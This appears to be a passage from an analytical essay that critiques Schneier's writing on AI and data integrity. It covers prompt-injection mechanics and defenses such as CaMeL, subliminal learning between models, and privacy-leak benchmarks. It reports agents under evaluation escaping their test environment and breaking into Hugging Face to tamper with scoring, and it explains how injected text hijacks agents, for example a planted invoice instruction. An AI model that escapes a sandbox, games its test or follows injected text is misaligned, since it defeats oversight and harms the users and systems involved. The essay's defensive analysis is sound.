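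The police went to the right address. When it announced charges in 2022, the Department of Justice described a warrant for Taylor's own home and alleged that officers had falsified the affidavit used to obtain it. A later indictment alleged that one former officer knowingly put false information in the warrant application and another approved it (Louisville Public Media, 2024). These remain allegations, and a judge had thrown out the most serious charges against both weeks before that indictment, according to the Associated Press.

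The disputed evidence was whether the suspect was receiving packages at Taylor's apartment. Officers had asked, and WDRB reported that police were told no packages were going there. According to Law&Crime, prosecutors alleged that the affidavit nevertheless said a postal inspector had verified the deliveries. Prosecutors also called a paragraph about databases that listed the suspect at Taylor's address "misleading," so there was some data behind the error. But if the allegations are true, the main failure was that officers had the correct information and swore to something else. The authors call this bad data, which makes an alleged deception sound like a clerical error. A signature on the affidavit would have shown only who swore to it, but the authors' idea of provenance could have helped in another form, if the judge had received the inspector's answer directly.

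In the same essay, Ottenheimer and Schneier cite a finding that at least 40 percent of the attributes data brokers supply about people are "not at all" accurate. It comes from *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2019), by Giridhari Venkatadri and colleagues, who used targeted ads to find out what brokers had recorded about 183 volunteers in the United States, then asked the volunteers whether it was true. Ottenheimer and Schneier quote the result correctly, but it applies to profiles sold for advertising and to a small group recruited online. It doesn't show how often banks or hospitals have the wrong information, and an agent would more often act on their records.

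The authors also cite people wrongly denied housing and a British dispute over false debt records. These cases make a good argument for a right to correct records, but a weaker one for wallets. The authors report that the journalist Julia Angwin sent corrections to the major data brokers and saw many of the errors return within six months. A correct record in Angwin's own wallet would have helped only if the brokers' customers had consulted it, and Solid can't require them to do that.

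### Is the category too broad?

"Integrity failure" covers an overflow bug, a biased picture and a phone scam, so the category may explain very little. The remedies in these cases included trimming trees, delaying a backup and checking the length of a list, and the label wouldn't have led anyone to them. The authors' narrower categories should be more useful, but the authors apply them loosely. They class Midjourney's tendency to draw chief executives as white men as a failure of contextual integrity, though no information flowed anywhere it shouldn't have. They class Tay as a processing failure, but a chatbot that obeys "repeat after me" reproduces its input accurately, and Tay's problem was that it lacked judgment about what to repeat.

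The authors' best reply is that the other two parts of the CIA triad are just as broad. "Confidentiality" covers a stolen laptop, a gossiping clerk and a broken cipher, but it's still useful because it prompts someone to ask who can see the data. "Integrity" could prompt someone to ask how anybody would know the data is wrong. A reader of the August repost, Mark C, offered a good example from *The Guardian*. Lloyds Bank had apparently merged a customer's records with those of her twin sister, who banked with another company in the group, and the mistake was discovered only when the customer couldn't activate a new card. There had been no break-in or outage, so a security team watching for those could easily have missed it.

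The name may also change what engineers do, judging by drug manufacturing. Popescu, the automation engineer who commented on the same post, described an industry that tests and validates any software that could affect a patient, down to the simplest laboratory equipment. But that industry also has regulators and detailed rules, which the word alone wouldn't have produced. The reply makes a convincing case for paying attention to integrity, but it doesn't show that one set of controls would fix such different failures.

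### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how to tamper with their test's scoring (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

The four categories fit this case poorly because they all concern how data is handled, and the problem here was the agents' own conduct. Calling it a processing failure because the agents didn't do what OpenAI intended would stretch "processing integrity" to cover any misbehavior, and nobody has a specification of good conduct to verify an agent against. Ottenheimer and Schneier write at the end of the *Spectrum* essay that people must be able to trust AI "especially to do what's right," but they propose no separate control for this.

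Some of their general measures still apply, including compartments, monitoring and reliable logs. The security experts Kahn cites recommend similar precautions, treating agents like employees who might go rogue. Those measures protect other systems from the agent, while most of the controls in the joint essays protect the agent from bad data. These agents could have broken in even if every file they read had been accurate and properly signed.

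## Schneier's wider case about AI integrity, and experiments on language models

Schneier has also written about integrity on his own and with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. Much of this work, including the undo button and the three stages of the web, appears in the joint essays too, and the abstract of his talk *Integrity in a World of AI* lists nearly the same four kinds of integrity. But outside the joint essays he pays more attention to the model that interprets the data, and he is much less sure that anyone knows how to make such a model trustworthy.

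### "Integrous" systems

Schneier's *The Age of Integrity* appeared in the May/June 2025 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, between the first joint essay and the last. He argues that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks. Small stickers on a road sign can make a driving system misread it, and a prompt injection makes a model follow instructions in text it was only supposed to process. He also counts any manipulation of the training data, the model, its output or the feedback it learns from. He defines integrity attacks so broadly that his claim is nearly true by definition, since the definition excludes almost nothing except eavesdropping on a system and shutting it down. He gives no figures for how often such attacks succeed or how much harm they do.

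He also proposed reviving "integrous" there, a few months before the *Spectrum* essay repeated the idea. One reader, Ian Stewart, posted the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s example from 1657, in which a good action needs an "integrous" cause. Another, Gary Stoneburner, suggested "correct" instead. That would be easier to understand, but it leaves out the guarantee of accuracy. A record can be correct by luck in a database that anybody could alter, and Schneier counts a system as breached if it doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when nobody has tampered with it.

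Schneier ends with research questions about how to measure integrity, build sensors whose output people can audit, and recover from a breach. He also raises a broader question. The internet's designers asked whether they could build a network that stays available even when parts of it fail, and Schneier asks the same about integrity. He says the answer isn't obvious either way. In a talk at the RSAC security conference, which SC Media covered in *RSAC 2026* (2026), he gave double-entry bookkeeping, copy editing and peer review as examples of how people manage it in other fields, where fallible people catch one another's mistakes.

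### Trust, regulation and the six requirements

In *AI and Trust* (2025), Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which relies on a person's character and reputation, from social trust, which relies on laws and technology that make strangers behave predictably. Asking a friend to deliver a package takes the first kind, and using the post office takes the second. He expects people to treat AI assistants as friends because they converse so naturally, even though they are services run by companies with their own interests. For example, an assistant might recommend an airline because the airline paid the assistant's maker.

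That example exposes a gap in the joint essays, because the assistant could cheat its user even if every fare it compared were accurate and signed. Schneier's remedy is regulation, including transparency laws, minimum security standards and penalties large enough to change companies' behavior. He writes that the market won't provide social trust on its own, even with standards such as Solid. The joint essays have much less about government and more about people looking after data they own.

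He returned to personal data in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), another *IEEE Security & Privacy* essay, which Inrupt summarized for businesses the following month. He proposes keeping each person's data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it, and sets six requirements:

1. The store holds data from many sources, including what other systems have inferred about the user.
2. Many different AI models can use it.
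3. It can prove that its data is accurate, for example to a bank considering a loan.
4. The user controls who sees which parts, can withdraw permission quickly, and can check who has looked.
5. It resists attackers who want to read the data and attackers who want to change it.
6. People can use it without security training.

The third and fourth requirements are hard to satisfy together. Schneier says a bank would want proof that the data is complete as well as accurate, but a borrower who can hide any record can't easily prove that she has hidden none. She would need outside help, such as a signed statement from a credit bureau listing all her debts.

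Mark Thompson, a reader of the essay, pointed out that if the AI agent fetches data from the store, people may end up relying on a model to follow the access rules, which models do unreliably. He wanted the software that grants permission to be kept separate from the model also.

In the essay, Schneier disclosed his work for Inrupt and called separate data stores "the only way we can have trustworthy AI assistants." Inrupt's *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026) went further and told companies that "the problem isn't the AI itself." Schneier and Raghavan had argued nearly the opposite three months earlier.

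### How a model comes to obey its data

They made that argument in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published in October 2025. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, which is how the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighter pilots' decisions. An agent booking a trip observes a page of flights, orients by interpreting the page in light of its training, decides on a flight, and acts by paying. Then it reads the confirmation page and repeats the loop.

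An attacker can interfere at every step. A web page can contain a hidden instruction, and someone may have planted false material in the training data months earlier. Training can reward the wrong behavior, and a tool can behave differently from its description. The agent also carries its conversation history from one pass to the next, so an instruction it picked up on the first page can still affect what it does on the tenth.

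Prompt injection works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all go into that sequence, and nothing in it reliably marks which tokens are instructions and which are material to read. The model has to infer the difference from the text itself, so an attacker can write text that looks like an instruction.

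Schneier and Raghavan consider the obvious defenses. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can include the same markers in that text. Developers can also train the model to rank some instructions above others, but an attacker can claim the higher rank for their own instructions. If developers add a second model to check the first, an attacker can try to fool both.

They conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A fast and smart agent acts on inputs nobody has verified. A smart and secure one checks everything, which is slow because, in their view, AI can't do the checking. A fast and secure one has limited abilities. Their later essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, from January 2026, gives the example of a drive-through ordering system that understands only food orders and passes anything else to a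 manager.

This trilemma describes real choices, but Schneier and Raghavan don't prove it. Some checks need neither AI nor much time. For example, ordinary software can confirm in a fraction of a second that a payment is going to an account the user has approved.

They also write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations." A reader called A Nonny Bunny objected that hospitals and shops are fairly reliable although they depend on people. Schneier's bookkeeping example supports this objection. But redundancy works best when the parts fail in different ways. Two clerks rarely make the same mistake, while an injection that works on one copy of a model will often work on another. Similarly, one fault shut down both of the Ariane 5's guidance units.

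### Do the tools exist or not?

In their August 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Ottenheimer and Schneier said that the tools for building systems with integrity "already exist" and that people mainly needed to change their thinking. Two months later, Schneier and Raghavan asked "whether the architecture permits integrity at all." In January 2026 they called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem," then wrote in the next paragraph that nobody knows whether a language model immune to it is possible. Schneier wrote in June 2026 that "we have no technical mechanisms to verify the integrity of an AI system," in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves*, a *Guardian* essay about Anthropic's Fable model.

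Schneier doesn't seem to have changed his mind after August. He had already called the question open in *The Age of Integrity*, and the August essay has a long list of research still to do.

A better explanation is that the confident claim applies to the tools that protect data, and the doubtful ones apply to the models that interpret it. Schneier and Raghavan come close to making this distinction in the October essay. They accept that engineers can add signatures and audit logs, then ask, "how do you checksum a thought?"

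This reconciles the positions only by narrowing the original claims. The August sentence is about *systems* with integrity, and a system that feeds signed data to a model that is easily misled lacks what the essay calls processing integrity. The June sentence is too strong in the other direction, because attestation and formal verification can each check part of an AI system, though not whether the model will interpret every input correctly.

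The word "unsolvable" is also too broad. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that AIs "have gotten much better at resisting prompt injection attacks." That improvement doesn't guarantee that any given attack will fail. If a model resists 99 of every 100 injections, an attacker who sends a thousand emails should expect about ten successes. A user might accept those odds for an agent that sorts her mail, since she can move a message back, but not for one that can empty her bank account.

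Schneier and Raghavan have since written about a different failure, in which an agent that nobody has attacked carries out a request in a way the user would never have wanted. Their *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) proposes measuring how often this happens, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. A harness is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools and limits what it can do, and they would run the same model in several harnesses to find out which limits work. They attribute the misbehavior to the model and harness together, and see the harness as a place where people can intervene. This is more hopeful than the October essay, because engineers can inspect and test a harness much as they would other software.

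### A boundary outside the model

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, is probably the best reply to Schneier and Raghavan's pessimism. Because a model may confuse data with instructions, CaMeL uses ordinary software to enforce the boundary between them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts.

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, and a scammer has planted text in the invoice telling AI systems to pay a different account. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan: find the invoice, read the amount, pay the plumber's account in her contacts. A second model reads the invoice and reports the amount, but it can't use tools. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each action, so it can refuse to send money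 to an account number that came from the invoice.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections, and the agent performed comparably on its tasks. This answers the October essay's objection to using two models, because an attacker can still fool the model that reads the invoice, but that model can't pay anyone. It also gives some support to the August essay, because CaMeL relies on compartments and provenance, which Ottenheimer and Schneier recommended. In his RSAC talk, Schneier called for a hard separation between content and command.

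The protection has limits. The planted text might cause the second model to report $900 for a $90 job, and the interpreter would record only that the figure came from the invoice. A policy could require the user to confirm large payments, but somebody has to write that policy and set the threshold. The design is also a poor fit for a request like "do whatever my sister asks in her email," because the agent has to take instructions from the email, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

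*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter inherits features of Python that make it hard to prove where information can flow. It also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain resources. A sandbox that permits email won't stop an injected instruction from sending private data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from.

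In the earlier referral letter example, CaMeL should block a hidden instruction to send the patient's files to an outside address, but it would do little to stop an instruction to leave an allergy out of the summary.

### Training data that looks harmless

In July 2025, in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*, Schneier quoted the abstract of a paper on traits that pass from one AI model to another. In one experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Data that looks benign can pass on harmful tendencies in the same way. Schneier saw this as one more reason for serious research into AI integrity.

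The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that it disappeared when the researchers used the same data to train a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and that it didn't always occur even between closely related versions of a model. The paper later appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

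This experiment makes a better case for provenance than most of the incidents in the joint essays. A person who read the numbers would find nothing about owls, and a signature wouldn't help. With a record of which model produced the numbers, a developer would know that the student shares that model's base and might inherit its traits. The developer would still have to test the teacher to learn what those traits are. The experiment doesn't show that agents pick up habits by reading one another's messages, since the student changed through training.

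### What models disclose about their users

In August 2026, Schneier's post *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* drew attention to two papers on whether models share personal information appropriately. The first, *CIMemories*, tests a chatbot's memory, the facts about a user that it keeps between conversations. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, about matters such as health, money and relationships. They gave models all of a person's details along with a task, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan, and had another model check which details appeared in the result.

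After one task, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1 percent of the details it should sometimes have withheld. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6 percent, and when the researchers ran each prompt five times it reached 25.1 percent. A detail counts as leaked if it appears even once where it shouldn't, so the total can only go up with use, and 25.1 percent is not the share of messages that contained a leak. Even a steady leak rate of 0.1 percent per task would produce almost 4 percent after 40 tasks. Still, a running total is a reasonable measure for an assistant that someone uses every day, because a leak can't be undone.

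Other models did worse. Over five runs, Claude 4 Sonnet leaked 44 percent of the details and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69 percent. GPT-4o leaked only 15 percent, but it also left out more than half of the information its tasks required. The researchers see a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, though it isn't strict, since GPT-5 leaked much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash and shared slightly more of what was needed.

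The researchers also used GPT-5 to decide what counted as improper. It judged each detail from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from those who guard their privacy closely to those who hardly care, and the researchers kept only the cases where every judgment agreed. So GPT-5 sometimes included details in a message that it consistently judged improper. Its errors seem to come partly from failing to apply its own judgments when writing.

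The numbers warrant caution. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the gaps may be ambiguous cases that the researchers left out on purpose. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, so the figures describe the models of 2025. But the problem persisted into 2026, when *CI-Work*, a test of agents doing simulated office work, found violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent among leading models. The more useful agents often committed more violations.

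The second paper, *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025), offers a partial remedy. Lan et al. first prompted models to reason about what was appropriate to share before answering, then trained them on only about 700 synthetic examples using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Improper disclosure fell substantially in models of several sizes and families, and the models remained about as good at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations.

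Instructions alone can help too. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that telling models to mind privacy made them share everything or nothing, but a more structured prompt, PrivacyChecker, did better in a different test. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that it cut leaks by OpenAI's o3 from 17.4 to 7.3 percent when the agent used two tools, but only from 22.6 to 16.4 percent when it used three.

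Later training can also undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model given further training to be helpful may start volunteering private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers who fix the problem would therefore have to retest after each round of training.

All of these remedies try to improve the model's judgment. A data wallet could make that judgment matter less by limiting which details the model sees. But with 147 details and an average of 45 tasks, one user would have more than 6,600 permissions to set, so most people would probably set them by folder. Folder permissions would not prevent some of GPT-5's mistakes. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82 percent of the financial details the office needed and 14 percent of those it should have withheld, and all of them would have been in the same folder.
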